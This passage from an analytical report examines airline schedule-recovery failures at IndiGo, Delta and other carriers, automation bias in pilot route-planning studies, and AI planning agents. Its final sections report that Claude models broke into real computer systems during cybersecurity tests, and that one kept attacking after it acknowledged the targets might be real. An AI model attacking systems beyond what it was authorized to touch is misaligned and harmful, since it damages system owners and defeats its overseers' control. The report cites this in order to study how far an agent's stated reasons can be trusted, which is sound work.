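The disruption at IndiGo, India's largest airline, involved no comparable computer failure. New rules that took full effect on 1 November 2025 gave pilots longer rest and limited their night landings. The aviation minister, Naidu, told parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* that the airline had assured the government it was ready for the rules.

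A month later it turned out not to be. ThePrint's *How pursuit for profit led to IndiGo's unravelling*, a Bloomberg reconstruction based on six unnamed insiders, begins with a computer fault that delayed late-night check-ins on 2 December. Bad weather, congestion and a new winter timetable added to the delays, and crews no longer matched their rosters, the duties planned for them in advance. IndiGo cancelled at least 70 flights on 3 December, 300 the next day and more than 1,000 the day after. The regulator later put the three-day total much higher, at 2,507 cancellations, and also counted 1,852 delays and more than 300,000 affected passengers.

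An official inquiry blamed "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for new rules, and weaknesses in software support and management oversight, according to The Wire's *DGCA Fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 Crore After December Flight Chaos* (2026). Business Today's *IndiGo flight disruptions* (2026) adds that the rosters kept crews on duty for as long as possible and left little margin for recovery. An optimizer will produce such rosters if its objective function rewards hours flown and includes no penalty for lost slack. But the weaknesses in software support could equally mean that the rostering program did not handle the new rules properly.

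A small loss of slack can disrupt many flights. Suppose an airline has 1,000 crews on duty and enough reserves to replace 20 of them. If delays push 1% of crews over a legal limit, the airline needs ten replacements and passengers notice nothing. If tighter rules raise the share to 4%, it needs 40, and 20 crews' flights have no replacement crew. Shakti Lumba, IndiGo's first head of operations, told Bloomberg that cancelling one of its flights would affect at least six. At that rate, 20 cancellations would disrupt at least 120 flights.

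It is less clear whether IndiGo had too few pilots. A newsletter by ASL India, retelling a Hindustan Times report, compares its 4,575 pilots with a benchmark of 3,684, which would mean a surplus of 891. The benchmark assumes six two-pilot crews for each of 307 aircraft. But IndiGo often turned its aircraft around in 20 or 25 minutes, compared with an industry average of 45. An aircraft that flies more legs a day needs more crews, so the benchmark may be too low. Asianet Newsable reports that the pilots' federation blamed a long-standing policy of lean staffing and said other airlines had planned in time. Air India had set its rostering software to the new rules at least two weeks before the deadline, according to Asia News Network's *IndiGo crisis reveals why India's new air safety rules are vital*.

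IndiGo's remedy resembled Comair's. On 5 December chief executive Pieter Elbers announced a "reboot of all our systems and schedules", with extra cancellations so that crews and aircraft would be in place the next morning (The Week's *IndiGo flight cancellations to continue for another week* (2025)). The airline operated only 706 flights that day. ThePrint reports that the government also put the new duty rules on hold, which removed a constraint that neither controllers nor software could change.

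The regulator held managers responsible. It ordered IndiGo to remove the senior vice president in charge of the control centre from operational duties and fined the airline 222 million rupees, or $2.45 million by FlightGlobal's conversion. The disruption cost IndiGo 5.77 billion rupees, according to AirInsight's *IndiGo*.

IndiGo has since offered to set up a permanent crisis management group, among other commitments, to settle a competition case over the cancellations. In the summary published with the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026), the airline calls the disruption a one-off and says the aviation regulator reached the same conclusion. That claim is hard to reconcile with the regulator's criticism of how IndiGo built its rosters.

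### Two cases from 2026

American Airlines had a smaller version of the Delta problem in January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern hit several of its hubs. If a cancellation removes a leg from the middle of a cabin crew member's trip, American's system marks the trip "failed continuity" until crew tracking repairs it. *Winter Storm Fern Update* (2026), from the cabin crew union APFA, describes crews waiting hours to reach crew tracking, and then longer for a hotel. The union helped 68 crews by online chat on Friday, 345 on Saturday and 360 on Sunday. These figures don't measure how many flights American cancelled for lack of crew. The airline offered cabin crew double pay to help it recover, according to Good Morning America (2026).

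Delta's trouble in the spring of 2026 is better documented, because both management and the union have given their versions. According to a company memo reported in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *As Delta flight delays mount, pilots and management point fingers* (2026), cancellations caused by pilot staffing were more than ten times their historical level and made up 35% of all cancellations. Management said pilots now accepted 2% of the trips they were offered, down from 37%, which tripled the time needed to cover a flight. The union blamed a pause in hiring, too few reserve pilots, and poor tools and training for crew schedulers. It attributed the fall in acceptances to too much overtime.

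Delta uses an automated system to offer these trips. View from the Wing's *Delta Cancels Hundreds Of Flights* explains that schedulers once phoned pilots one by one in order of seniority, whereas the system can contact many at once. An insider quoted in One Mile at a Time's *Fascinating* says that each pilot in turn then gets 12 minutes to acknowledge the trip. If none does, schedulers must use a manual emergency procedure, and Delta had staffed their department on the assumption that automation would do the work. Both sources are blogs that rely on unnamed people, so these details are less certain than the acceptance rates.

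Still, a rough calculation shows why the acceptance rates matter. If each pilot accepts with probability $a$, the airline needs an average of $1/a$ offers to get one acceptance. That is 2.7 offers at 37% and 50 at 2%. At 12 minutes per offer, the average wait would grow from about half an hour to ten hours. Delta's actual time only tripled, so schedulers probably switched to the manual procedure long before the fiftieth offer. Pilots were refusing the software's proposals on a large scale, not being overruled by it.

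### The closest thing to a case of overruling

Some bad crew assignments could have been cases of software overruling people, but there is too little evidence to tell. At IndiGo, for example, one flight took off with three cabin crew members meant for another flight, which was then stuck without them. ThePrint's account doesn't establish whether a program or a person put them on the wrong flight, or whether anyone objected.

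The closest allegation comes from a forum post of 29 July 2025 by Orbitconundrum (2025), who implied that they worked in Delta's control centre. They alleged that new software for reassigning crews had taken crew members off flights due to leave within 20 minutes, assigned several crews to the same trip, and left flights uncovered until five or ten minutes before departure. According to the post, colleagues who understood the consequences then had to fix the problems.

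This is very weak evidence. It was the account's only post at the time, and it names no flight, date or document that anyone could check. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution confirms some of the background, including high turnover in crew scheduling and Delta's growing use of new technology there, but not the incidents.

Even if the post is accurate, it describes only part of what would count as software overruling people. The writer says the people running the software could not tell how badly it performed, so they presumably accepted its plans without objecting. The people who knew better worked elsewhere in the control centre, and the post doesn't describe any of them trying to prevent a particular change.

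Union grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken a contract, also come close to showing software overruling people. United's cabin crew union won one after the airline kept reassigning people whose first reassignment had been cancelled before they left their base (United AFA's *One & Done Reassignments Grievance (EWR 1040-19)*). United carried on after the union objected, but the union blames crew scheduling, not software. United AFA's *Settlement of NODs* records another dispute about reassignments, which ended in an agreement on how to apply the contract.

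Software is central to a third United dispute. In *Robocalls Lead the Way*, United AFA objects that management introduced automated notices of schedule changes without the union's agreement. But these notices only tell crew members about a decision, which either a person or a program might have made.

Unions seem to expect more such disputes. In August 2026, labour lawyers Bonomo and Bongiovanni (2026, *AI Summit for IAM Air Union Leaders Day 1*) advised airline union leaders to treat software that schedules, assigns or disciplines members as a contract issue, ask the airline for notice and information, and preserve the right to file a grievance. Their advice shows that unions are worried, but it is not evidence that software has overruled anyone.

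The known public record therefore contains no well-documented case of software overruling people in airline recovery. One could still exist in arbitration awards, dispatchers' union papers or the confidential safety reports that aviation staff send to NASA, because a person who was overruled might well have recorded it there.

### Why overruling leaves little trace

An airline's logs may not show when a controller disagreed with the software. Suppose a controller argues that a swap will fail, but the shift manager prefers the software's plan and tells the controller to publish it. The log then shows that the controller approved the plan.

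Airlines also seldom publish logs of rejected advice, whether it came from software or from a person. A few cases of software overruling controllers could go unnoticed in the SWISS figures from Davies and colleagues. If controllers had published one in a thousand of the study's 6,797 plans against their own judgment, that would be about seven plans, and every reported figure would be the same.

Grievances are a poor substitute because the union can win one only if the airline broke the contract. United's cabin crew filed 1,568 worksheets in 2025 asking their union to look into possible violations, according to United AFA's *MEC Grievance Committee Quarterly Update*. That count would leave out anyone who thought an assignment was senseless but allowed by the contract.

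Official inquiries have a different gap, because they usually follow disasters. A controller who loses an argument over one cancellation may be right, but the mistake strands a planeload of passengers, which no government investigates. Staff may also have reasons to keep quiet. Bloomberg's six sources on IndiGo asked not to be named, and the forum writer used a pseudonym.

### The breakdowns by cause

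The table separates the causes the evidence supports. "Not reported" means the available accounts don't identify the cause, not that they rule it out.

| Breakdown | Software unavailable | Data out of date | Part of the problem left out | Person overruled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comair, 2004 | Yes, for about a day | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Southwest, 2022 | No | Yes, crew records | Yes, aircraft plans took little account of crews | No clear case |
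| Delta, 2024 | Yes, at first | Yes, crew tracking | Not reported | Not reported |
| IndiGo, 2025 | Only a check-in fault | Not reported | Probably, the value of spare time | Not reported |
| American, January 2026 | Not reported | Yes, broken crew trips | Not reported | Not reported |
| Delta, spring 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Possibly, how often pilots decline trips | Not reported |

At Southwest, at American and at Delta in 2024, crews waited hours to reach the people who could correct their schedules, so faster software would have helped only if the corrections had reached it in time. Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* describes the same difficulty on an ordinary day, when the staff handling aircraft, crew and dispatch must all check the same version of a plan and start again if conditions change before they finish.

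An airline can also break down without any software failure. During the week of Comair's shutdown, US Airways cancelled 405 flights and delayed more than 3,900, and passengers filed nearly 72,000 baggage claims. Mead found that the airline's managers knew they were short of baggage handlers and cabin crew, and had planned to cover the gap partly with overtime. When they ordered baggage handlers in Philadelphia to stay late on 23 December, most refused or went home sick.

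## Do people notice when a proposed plan is bad?

A bad plan can go ahead without anyone being overruled if the reviewer sees nothing wrong. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to give a computer's suggestion too much weight and to look less hard for evidence against it.

The closest test of this in airline planning dates from the early 1990s and concerned the route of a single flight, not a whole schedule. But much like a controller with a recovery plan, the participants had to look at a computer's proposal and decide whether to use it.

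### Thirty pilots and three versions of one tool

For *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot's session lasted about three hours, half of it training. After the training, the pilots worked through four cases in which a flight had just taken off and had storms ahead, and decided what the aircraft should do.

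The tool displayed the weather on a map, both at that moment and as forecast for an hour later. For any route, it calculated the best altitudes, the arrival time and the fuel left on landing. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in the details.
- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
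- In the automatic version, they had both functions, but the computer had already put its own route on the screen when the case began. It chose a route that would avoid all turbulence and rain if the forecast was right.

All the pilots had access to the same weather data, so the versions differed only in whether the computer proposed a route, and when.

### The route between two thunderstorms

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had scattered thunderstorms ahead, some of them too tall to fly over. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two large, severe storms, although a route further west was better. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown together and closed the gap. The computer did not account for this possibility because it treated the forecast as certain, much as an optimizer treats a mechanic's 16:00 estimate.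 The researchers chose the case because it exposed this weakness.

One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three with the on-request version and four with the automatic one. The table gives the results for all four cases. For the second and fourth cases, the counts include pilots who went the same way round the storm as the computer's route, even if they did not follow it exactly.

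| Case | Quality of the computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | Good | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | Slightly faster, but the storm was moving towards it | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

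Most pilots rejected the poor suggestion. Six out of ten turned it down even when it was on the screen from the start, although the computer had given them reasonable routes in the two previous cases. But that rate would be too low for an airline that relies on a person to catch bad plans.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, an early manuscript on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That is a strong claim for a difference between one pilot and four, and Layton and colleagues give no significance test for it. If the design had made no difference, and five of these 20 pilots were going to choose the eastern route anyway, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about 30% of the time. To reliably detect a real difference between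 10% and 40%, the researchers would have needed about 30 pilots per design.

The first case is much stronger evidence that suggestions influence people. Only two pilots with the sketching version chose the computer's route, compared with nine in each of the other groups, and differences this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries. But the computer's route was reasonable here, so following it did no harm. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that suggestions change what people choose, but only tentative evidence of how often they lead people into a bad plan.

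### How a finished route changes what people examine

The researchers asked the pilots to think aloud, which makes it possible to follow what happened in the first case. All 30 pilots decided to pass north of the storm. With the sketching version, they then typically went through these steps:

1. The pilot built the route one leg at a time. North of the storm, he reached a navigation point where he could either turn towards the destination or stay further north.
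2. To choose the next leg, he zoomed in on that part of the map. The enlarged map showed that the direct leg passed close to the forecast position of the storm.
3. This made him consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and he chose the leg further from the storm.

A pilot who received a finished route never had to make the choice in step 1. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the map of the whole country and decided it was fine. At that scale, the route clearly avoided the storm, and the tool's figures showed it saved time and fuel. One pilot said, "That looks like about what I would have in mind."

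In all three groups, at least eight out of ten pilots opened the storm radar in every case, and the groups did not differ clearly in how many checked the winds or weather fronts. The only clear difference was in the first case, where all ten pilots with the sketching version displayed the network of airways, compared with five with the automatic version. So the suggestion had little effect on which weather displays the pilots opened, and mainly affected how closely they looked at the map and what question they were trying to answer.

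The pilots with the sketching version also considered more alternatives. Six of them worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

The researchers had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they did not foresee it in this case. They admit that they, like the pilots with the automatic version, had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

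### Why checking alternatives did not always help

The third case contradicts the idea that people accept bad plans because they are lazy. Pilots with the automatic version chose the poor route most often, yet nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five with the sketching version and three with the on-request version.

Several of these pilots created a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it. They had no other plausible alternative, so they went back to the computer's route. They do not seem to have asked what might go wrong between the two storms.

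Layton and colleagues identify this as elimination by aspects, a shortcut described by the psychologist Amos Tversky for rejecting an option because of a single flaw instead of comparing it with the others as a whole. The tool displayed the turbulence on the western route as a warning word next to the leg. The eastern route's main flaw was that the forecast might be wrong, which the tool had no way to show.

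One pilot who chose the eastern route said afterwards that he would have preferred the western one. Another pilot, who used the on-request version, found moderate turbulence on his western route too. He kept the route and raised the altitude of that leg to avoid the turbulence, whereas the others treated it as a reason to drop the plan.

A controller could make the same mistake. Suppose the software proposes a plan that depends on an aircraft being repaired by 16:00. The controller works out an alternative, notices that it would strand 12 passengers in Denver, and publishes the software's plan instead. The screen shows the stranded passengers but not the chance that the repair will overrun. This controller did examine an alternative, but held it to a stricter standard than the software's plan.

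The sketching version did not prevent such errors either. The one pilot who used it and chose the eastern route built that route himself, picking at each navigation point the next leg that looked furthest from a storm. He never compared the whole route with a western one, and he too said later that the western route was clearly better. Layton and colleagues therefore reject the simple rule that people will catch errors if they stay involved in the work. They also consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because it doesn't identify which part of the evaluation a pilot left out.

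### Do dispatchers react in the same way?

The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers (NASA report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) then drew on these dispatchers and 30 pilots, probably the same 30 as before. By "brittleness" they mean that software can fail in situations its designers oversimplified or did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision.

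Smith and colleagues conclude that this safeguard is weaker if the computer makes its suggestion while the person is still evaluating the problem. An early suggestion can change how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives, and a poor one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

The dispatchers make this evidence more relevant to control centres, but the groups were still small. If the researchers divided the dispatchers evenly and the pilots are the same, each version had about 19 people in total.

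Little research seems to have followed in control centres. Akhtar points out in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that studies of how staff there make decisions have not yet examined whether AI recommendations anchor a dispatcher's first assessment, so that the dispatcher starts from the recommendation and doesn't move far enough from it. Akhtar is a licensed dispatcher in Qatar, and his paper is a review with no new experiment. The 1990s experiments partly answer his question, but only for older software and one flight at a time.

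Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines declined about two-thirds of the Flyways software's suggestions in the 2020 trial, which may seem to contradict these results. But according to Aerospace America, the software sends an alert while the dispatcher is in the middle of planning a route. The dispatcher may therefore already have a route to compare with the suggestion, unlike a pilot with the automatic version. Nobody has tested whether this explains the refusals, and dispatchers also have legal reasons to be cautious.

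A high refusal rate doesn't prove that people notice bad suggestions, either. Suppose software makes 100 suggestions, of which 10 are poor, and a dispatcher accepts 32. If the dispatcher chooses at random, about three of the accepted suggestions will be poor. If the dispatcher can recognize the poor suggestions, none of them will be accepted. The acceptance rate is 32% in both cases.

### What a good suggestion is worth

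In the second case, some pilots without suggestions chose a worse route. The storm blocked the direct route from Oakland to Joliet. Pilots would have tailwinds if they went north around it and headwinds if they went south, though the southern gap looked attractive because the storm was smaller there. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never opened the wind map. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north.

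Pilots working without suggestions also had trouble in the third case. One went around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. He is one of the nine who avoided the computer's poor suggestion, so the results for the sketching version look better than they were.

Alaska Airlines told Popular Science that more recent software produced routes about 5.3 minutes faster on average than those its dispatchers devised. This is the company's own estimate, but it is close enough to the eight minutes in the second case to be plausible.

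Whether automatic suggestions help overall depends on how often they are poor. Let $q$ be the share of flights with a poor suggestion, $b$ the average time that a good suggestion saves, $d$ the increase in the chance of choosing a poor route when the computer suggests it, and $K$ the cost of that choice, expressed in minutes. On average, the suggestions are worth having if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,d\,K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{b}{b+dK}$$

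In the second case, without a suggestion, four pilots in ten lost eight minutes, so $b$ is 3.2 minutes. In the third, the share choosing the poor route rose from 10% to 40%, so $d$ is 0.3. Suppose a poor route loses the equivalent of two hours, perhaps because the aircraft has to divert. The suggestions then do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 8% of them are poor. If a poor route loses the equivalent of ten hours, the limit falls below 2%.

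These limits are rough because each is based on only 20 pilots, and some thunderstorm risks can't sensibly be converted into minutes. The experiment also can't provide $q$, because the researchers chose to include a poor suggestion in one case in four. They were studying how pilots reason, not whether an airline should buy the tool.

The age of the tool matters less than it may seem. Current software has better forecasts and can search far more options, which should reduce $q$, but it doesn't necessarily reduce $d$, because a reviewer given a finished plan can still skip the intermediate choices where a problem would have been visible. People may also check less carefully as software improves, because they find problems less often.

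Some researchers still consider this a problem for pilots. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) argues that a recommendation pushes pilots to reason backwards from the proposed decision. It compares this kind of support with a system that helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight, including when nothing is wrong.

A recovery plan is probably harder to check than a route. The pilots in the experiment could see the whole eastern route and both storms on one map. A SWISS controller may receive changes to more than 100 rotations, and no single display can show everything that might go wrong with them. But the controller can ask colleagues, while the pilots worked alone.

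### Reviewing plans made by language models

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) studied 248 people using AI agents built on language models for six everyday tasks with different levels of risk, including booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one step at a time in a simulation. The researchers examined how people's involvement in each stage affected their trust in the agent and the results they achieved with it.

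The agents worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But people too easily trusted an agent whose plan merely seemed plausible.

A plausible plan can be hard to reject when its flaw is a missing step. In an invented example, an agent plans to book a trip in four steps: search for flights, choose the cheapest, enter the passenger's details and pay. Each step is sensible, but the plan never checks that the connection leaves enough time to change planes. A reader would have to think of that check themselves, as the pilots had to think of a risk that the map didn't show.

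The two studies agree on this, although one used experienced pilots and the other used everyday tasks. A plan can look good to a reviewer because of what it leaves out.

Layton and colleagues included a group of pilots who received no suggestions, so their study can compare what people chose with and without the computer's plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* compared different amounts of human involvement, with the agent supplying the planning. With over eight times as many participants, it is better suited to measuring how involvement affects results, but it does not show whether people would have made fewer mistakes by planning the tasks themselves.

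The study also separates planning from execution, unlike the flight-planning experiment, in which pilots only chose a route and nobody flew it. When an agent carries out its plan step by step, a person has another chance to notice a mistake. Someone who overlooked the short connection in the plan may see it when the agent selects a particular flight. But this works only if the person is still watching and the mistake becomes visible before the agent pays.

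### Losing the skill to check

The pilots in the 1994 experiment had learned to judge weather without the tool, so they had a good chance of recognizing a poor route. A pilot who had always worked with automatic suggestions might do worse.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, so the remaining manual work is mostly the hardest cases. But skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a process behaves mostly by controlling it, so an operator who takes over only occasionally needs more skill than before but gets less practice.

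For example, suppose a controller repairs 200 disruptions a year, and ten of them are unusual. If software takes over the 190 ordinary ones, the controller practises ten times a year instead of 200, and only on problems that the software could not solve. A new controller would have no ordinary cases to learn from. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators might not have those skills.

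She also doubted that a person could check a computer's decisions in real time. If the computer makes better decisions because it considers more data faster, the person can't repeat its reasoning and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The pilots who glanced at a finished route on a national map were judging it in roughly this way.

Medicine has much better measurements of lost skill than airlines do. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of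 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively without them, a change of habit that might be easier to reverse.

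The Polish study also differs from the flight-planning experiment because it measured how well doctors work without the AI, while a controller reviewing a proposed plan has the software's answer on the screen. A controller who can no longer build a good plan quickly by hand might still recognize a bad one. Bainbridge's argument suggests that both abilities will decline, because both depend on experience of how disruptions develop, but the Polish study tested only unaided work.

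For control centres, there is still more argument than evidence. Akhtar warns that AI could erode the expertise dispatchers use to recognize how to handle an unusual event, but he has no measurements. At Southwest and Comair, scheduling so many crews by hand was too much work for the available staff, however good they were, so those breakdowns don't show that anyone had lost a skill.

SWISS controllers still make most schedule changes by hand, so they get plenty of practice in ordinary repairs. They are probably most at risk of losing their skill at planning the next day's aircraft assignments, because the Schedule Optimizer now does most of that planning.

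## What changes when the planner is an AI agent?

A recovery optimizer reads times and numbers from databases and returns a schedule. A planning agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans several steps and may carry them out through other software. It can read both a mechanic's message and the ready time in the maintenance database, so it may be able to use some of the informal knowledge that optimizers lack. But it can also misread a duty rule or send a crew to the wrong city before a controller has looked at the plan.

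### The agents on offer

In early October 2026, the aviation software company Jeppesen ForeFlight announced its first three agents for airlines. According to *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026), Trip Trading helps crew members exchange trips, and Target Mastery helps planners build crew schedules. Augmented Ops Control is the closest to a recovery optimizer, since it evaluates possible responses when an aircraft or crew problem disrupts the day's schedule.

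According to the company, the system can account for fatigue, reserve coverage, cost and crew connections. Reserve coverage is one of the factors a simple model would leave out, though an ordinary optimizer could include it too.

Jeppesen ForeFlight says that the agents give reasons for their recommendations, and that people remain responsible for acting on those recommendations. The company is looking for airlines to join a development phase and expects a wider release in early 2027.

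However, airlines can choose how much people decide. In its July announcement of the underlying platform, Airflow, Jeppesen ForeFlight offered customers "as much or as little human control over key decisions" as they need. Daleo (2026), in *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*, also reports that oversight is adjustable and that the company plans hundreds of agents. So an airline that starts with agents that only make recommendations could later let some act on their own.

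All of this comes from the seller. SWISS has published how many plans from its optimizer were used by controllers and what those plans saved. There is no comparable figure yet for Augmented Ops Control, and no comparison of it with a controller or an optimizer on the same disruption.

Airlines have published little about their own agents. CAPA's *AI*, an October 2026 analysis that draws on an industry event in London, covers disruption management as a use of AI and names the difficulty of validating decisions as an obstacle. *Is AI is living up to its promises for the industry?* (Corry, 2026) reports on a panel about that question at the June annual meeting of IATA, the airline association. Neither gives a measured result for an agent that repairs schedules.

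Oliver Wyman's *Airlines need more than new tech to cut disruption impacts* reports that many carriers invested heavily in AI and optimization, then found that this was not enough without better data and different ways of working. The consultancy sells advice on these things, but its account fits the SWISS project, where most of the developers worked on data and user interfaces.

Agents will probably have to work through conventional software for years. In October 2026 the technology company SITA agreed to buy Flightscape, a set of programs for crew management, flight planning and operations control, for $500 million. SITA says more than 90 airlines use Flightscape every day, according to Airways Magazine.

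### What researchers have tested

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a language-model agent repairs a realistic airline schedule with aircraft, crews and passengers. Recent work on airline recovery, such as the system by Rodrigues and colleagues, still relies on solvers. The closest research on agents deals with other kinds of schedules.

*ALAS* (2025) describes a group of language-model agents that carry out a plan and revise it when a machine fails, an arrival is late or someone adds a task. Each agent has a partner that takes over if the agent's step goes wrong. The system tries a small local repair first. It penalizes changes that disturb work already under way, and stops rearranging tasks once the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If it finds no acceptable repair, it halts the whole plan to keep the problem from spreading.

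Most of this would suit an airline, and the penalty resembles the one SWISS places on crew changes. Halting is more of a problem, because an airline that stops its plan still has aircraft in the air and passengers at the gates. In *ALAS*, the language model that wrote the plan also tracks the constraints and checks progress against them. If it misreads a constraint when planning, it could misread it the same way when checking and miss the error.

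In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had a language model decide the order in which arriving aircraft should land. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model reduced conflicts and total delay, even at airports where traditional methods struggle. This is a real scheduling result, but landing slots are only one of the resources that a recovery plan has to allocate.

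*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) evaluates how agents revise one traveller's itinerary after a disruption, and *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) evaluates them on emergency procedures in a single aircraft. Neither measures how well an agent would decide which of 40 late flights should get the only reserve crew in Denver. Language models have improved so quickly that the 2024 runway result is weak evidence about current ones. An airline could learn more by testing an agent on replays of its own past disruptions.

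### Reading messages and phone calls

Software that turns aviation language into ordinary text is developing quickly. Jeppesen ForeFlight's ClearNotams rewrites the coded notices that warn pilots of problems such as closed runways, and keeps the original wording so that users can check the result (AIN, 2026). The company is also working with Archer Aviation to transcribe spoken air traffic control instructions in real time (Daleo, 2026, *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile*). No published study seems to have tested whether an agent makes better recovery plans using such transcripts, and even a very accurate transcript would not show that it does.

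An AI agent could help a lot where the missing information is simple. At Southwest in 2022, crews knew where they were but waited hours on the phone to tell the schedulers. If a storm left 300 crew records wrong and schedulers could correct 60 an hour by phone, the last crew would wait five hours. If the crews sent text messages instead, an agent might enter all 300 within minutes. With an error rate of 3%, nine records would still be wrong, and nobody would know which. The airline could catch most of these errors by asking each crew to confirm its entry, if labour agreements allow that.

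A mechanic's doubts are harder to read. In the earlier repair example, replacing the aircraft cost €60,000, while keeping it cost an average of €80,000 for the quarter of repairs that mechanics had doubts about and €48,000 for the rest. A controller who replaced the aircraft only when mechanics had doubts saved an average of €5,000 per repair compared with always keeping it.

Now suppose that an agent has to find the doubts in the mechanics' messages. Let $h$ be the share of real doubts that it recognizes, and $f$ the share of other messages that it mistakes for doubts. Each recognized doubt saves €20,000 on average, and each false alarm wastes €12,000. The average saving per repair is

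$$0.25 \times 20{,}000\,h - 0.75 \times 12{,}000\,f = 5{,}000h - 9{,}000f$$

An agent that recognizes 80% of the doubts and raises false alarms on 10% of the other messages saves €3,100, or about three-fifths of what the controller saves. If it raises false alarms on half of the other messages, it loses €500 per repair, even though it still recognizes 80% of the doubts. An airline could measure both rates on old messages before it uses an agent on a live schedule.

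The agent can use only what somebody has written down or said on a recorded line. Controllers often have to phone and ask for information that nobody has put into words before the call. An agent could message a mechanic with the same question, but the mechanic may be less frank in writing than on the phone with a colleague.

### Agent and optimizer compared

The table compares an optimizer with an agent that works without one.

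| | Recovery optimizer | Planning agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Data fields that somebody has defined and filled in | The same fields, plus messages, notes and transcripts |
| Rules | Every plan satisfies the constraints in the model | May misread a rule or lose track of it |
| Cost | Searches many combinations against a stated formula | May settle for the first plausible plan |
| New kinds of repair | Only those that somebody has programmed | Can suggest others, such as a shuttle from a nearby airport |
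| Reasons | Costs that anyone can add up again | A written explanation, which may not match how it reached the plan |
| Action | Returns a plan for somebody to publish | Can act through any system that it has access to |

Rules matter most in large repairs, where small error rates add up. Suppose an agent changes 300 crew assignments and applies the duty rules correctly 99.5% of the time. If its errors are independent of one another, the chance that every assignment is legal is

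$$0.995^{300} \approx 22\%$$

An optimizer that tests each assignment with the airline's own rule program, as the SWISS system does, avoids this problem as long as the program is right. The airline can run the agent's plan through the same program, so these errors are fairly easy to catch. They are harder to catch when the rule exists only in an email or a new labour agreement that nobody has programmed yet. An agent's ability to read would also help most with those rules.

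### Can a controller rely on the agent's reasons?

A controller can easily verify an optimizer's reasons by adding up the costs of each plan. An agent's explanation is easier to read, but a language model writes it the same way it writes the plan, and nothing guarantees that the stated reason is why it chose that plan.

One way to test a supposed reason for an agent's behaviour is to change that reason and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, tried this after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations, so an obvious explanation was that the models thought the targets were fictional. Anthropic then edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but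 still attacked, so believing the targets were fictional can't be the full explanation.

This was a cybersecurity exercise, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The method would carry over to airlines easily enough. If an agent explains that it delayed a flight because reserve crews were scarce, the airline can give it the same case with plenty of reserves. If the agent still delays the flight and gives a different reason, a controller should put less trust in its explanations. (A single repeat proves little, because there may be two good reasons for the same delay.)

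### When an agent acts before anyone has looked

When an optimizer cancels a flight in its model, nothing happens until a controller publishes the plan, whereas an AI agent with access to email, booking sites or the crew system can make real changes while it is still working on the task.

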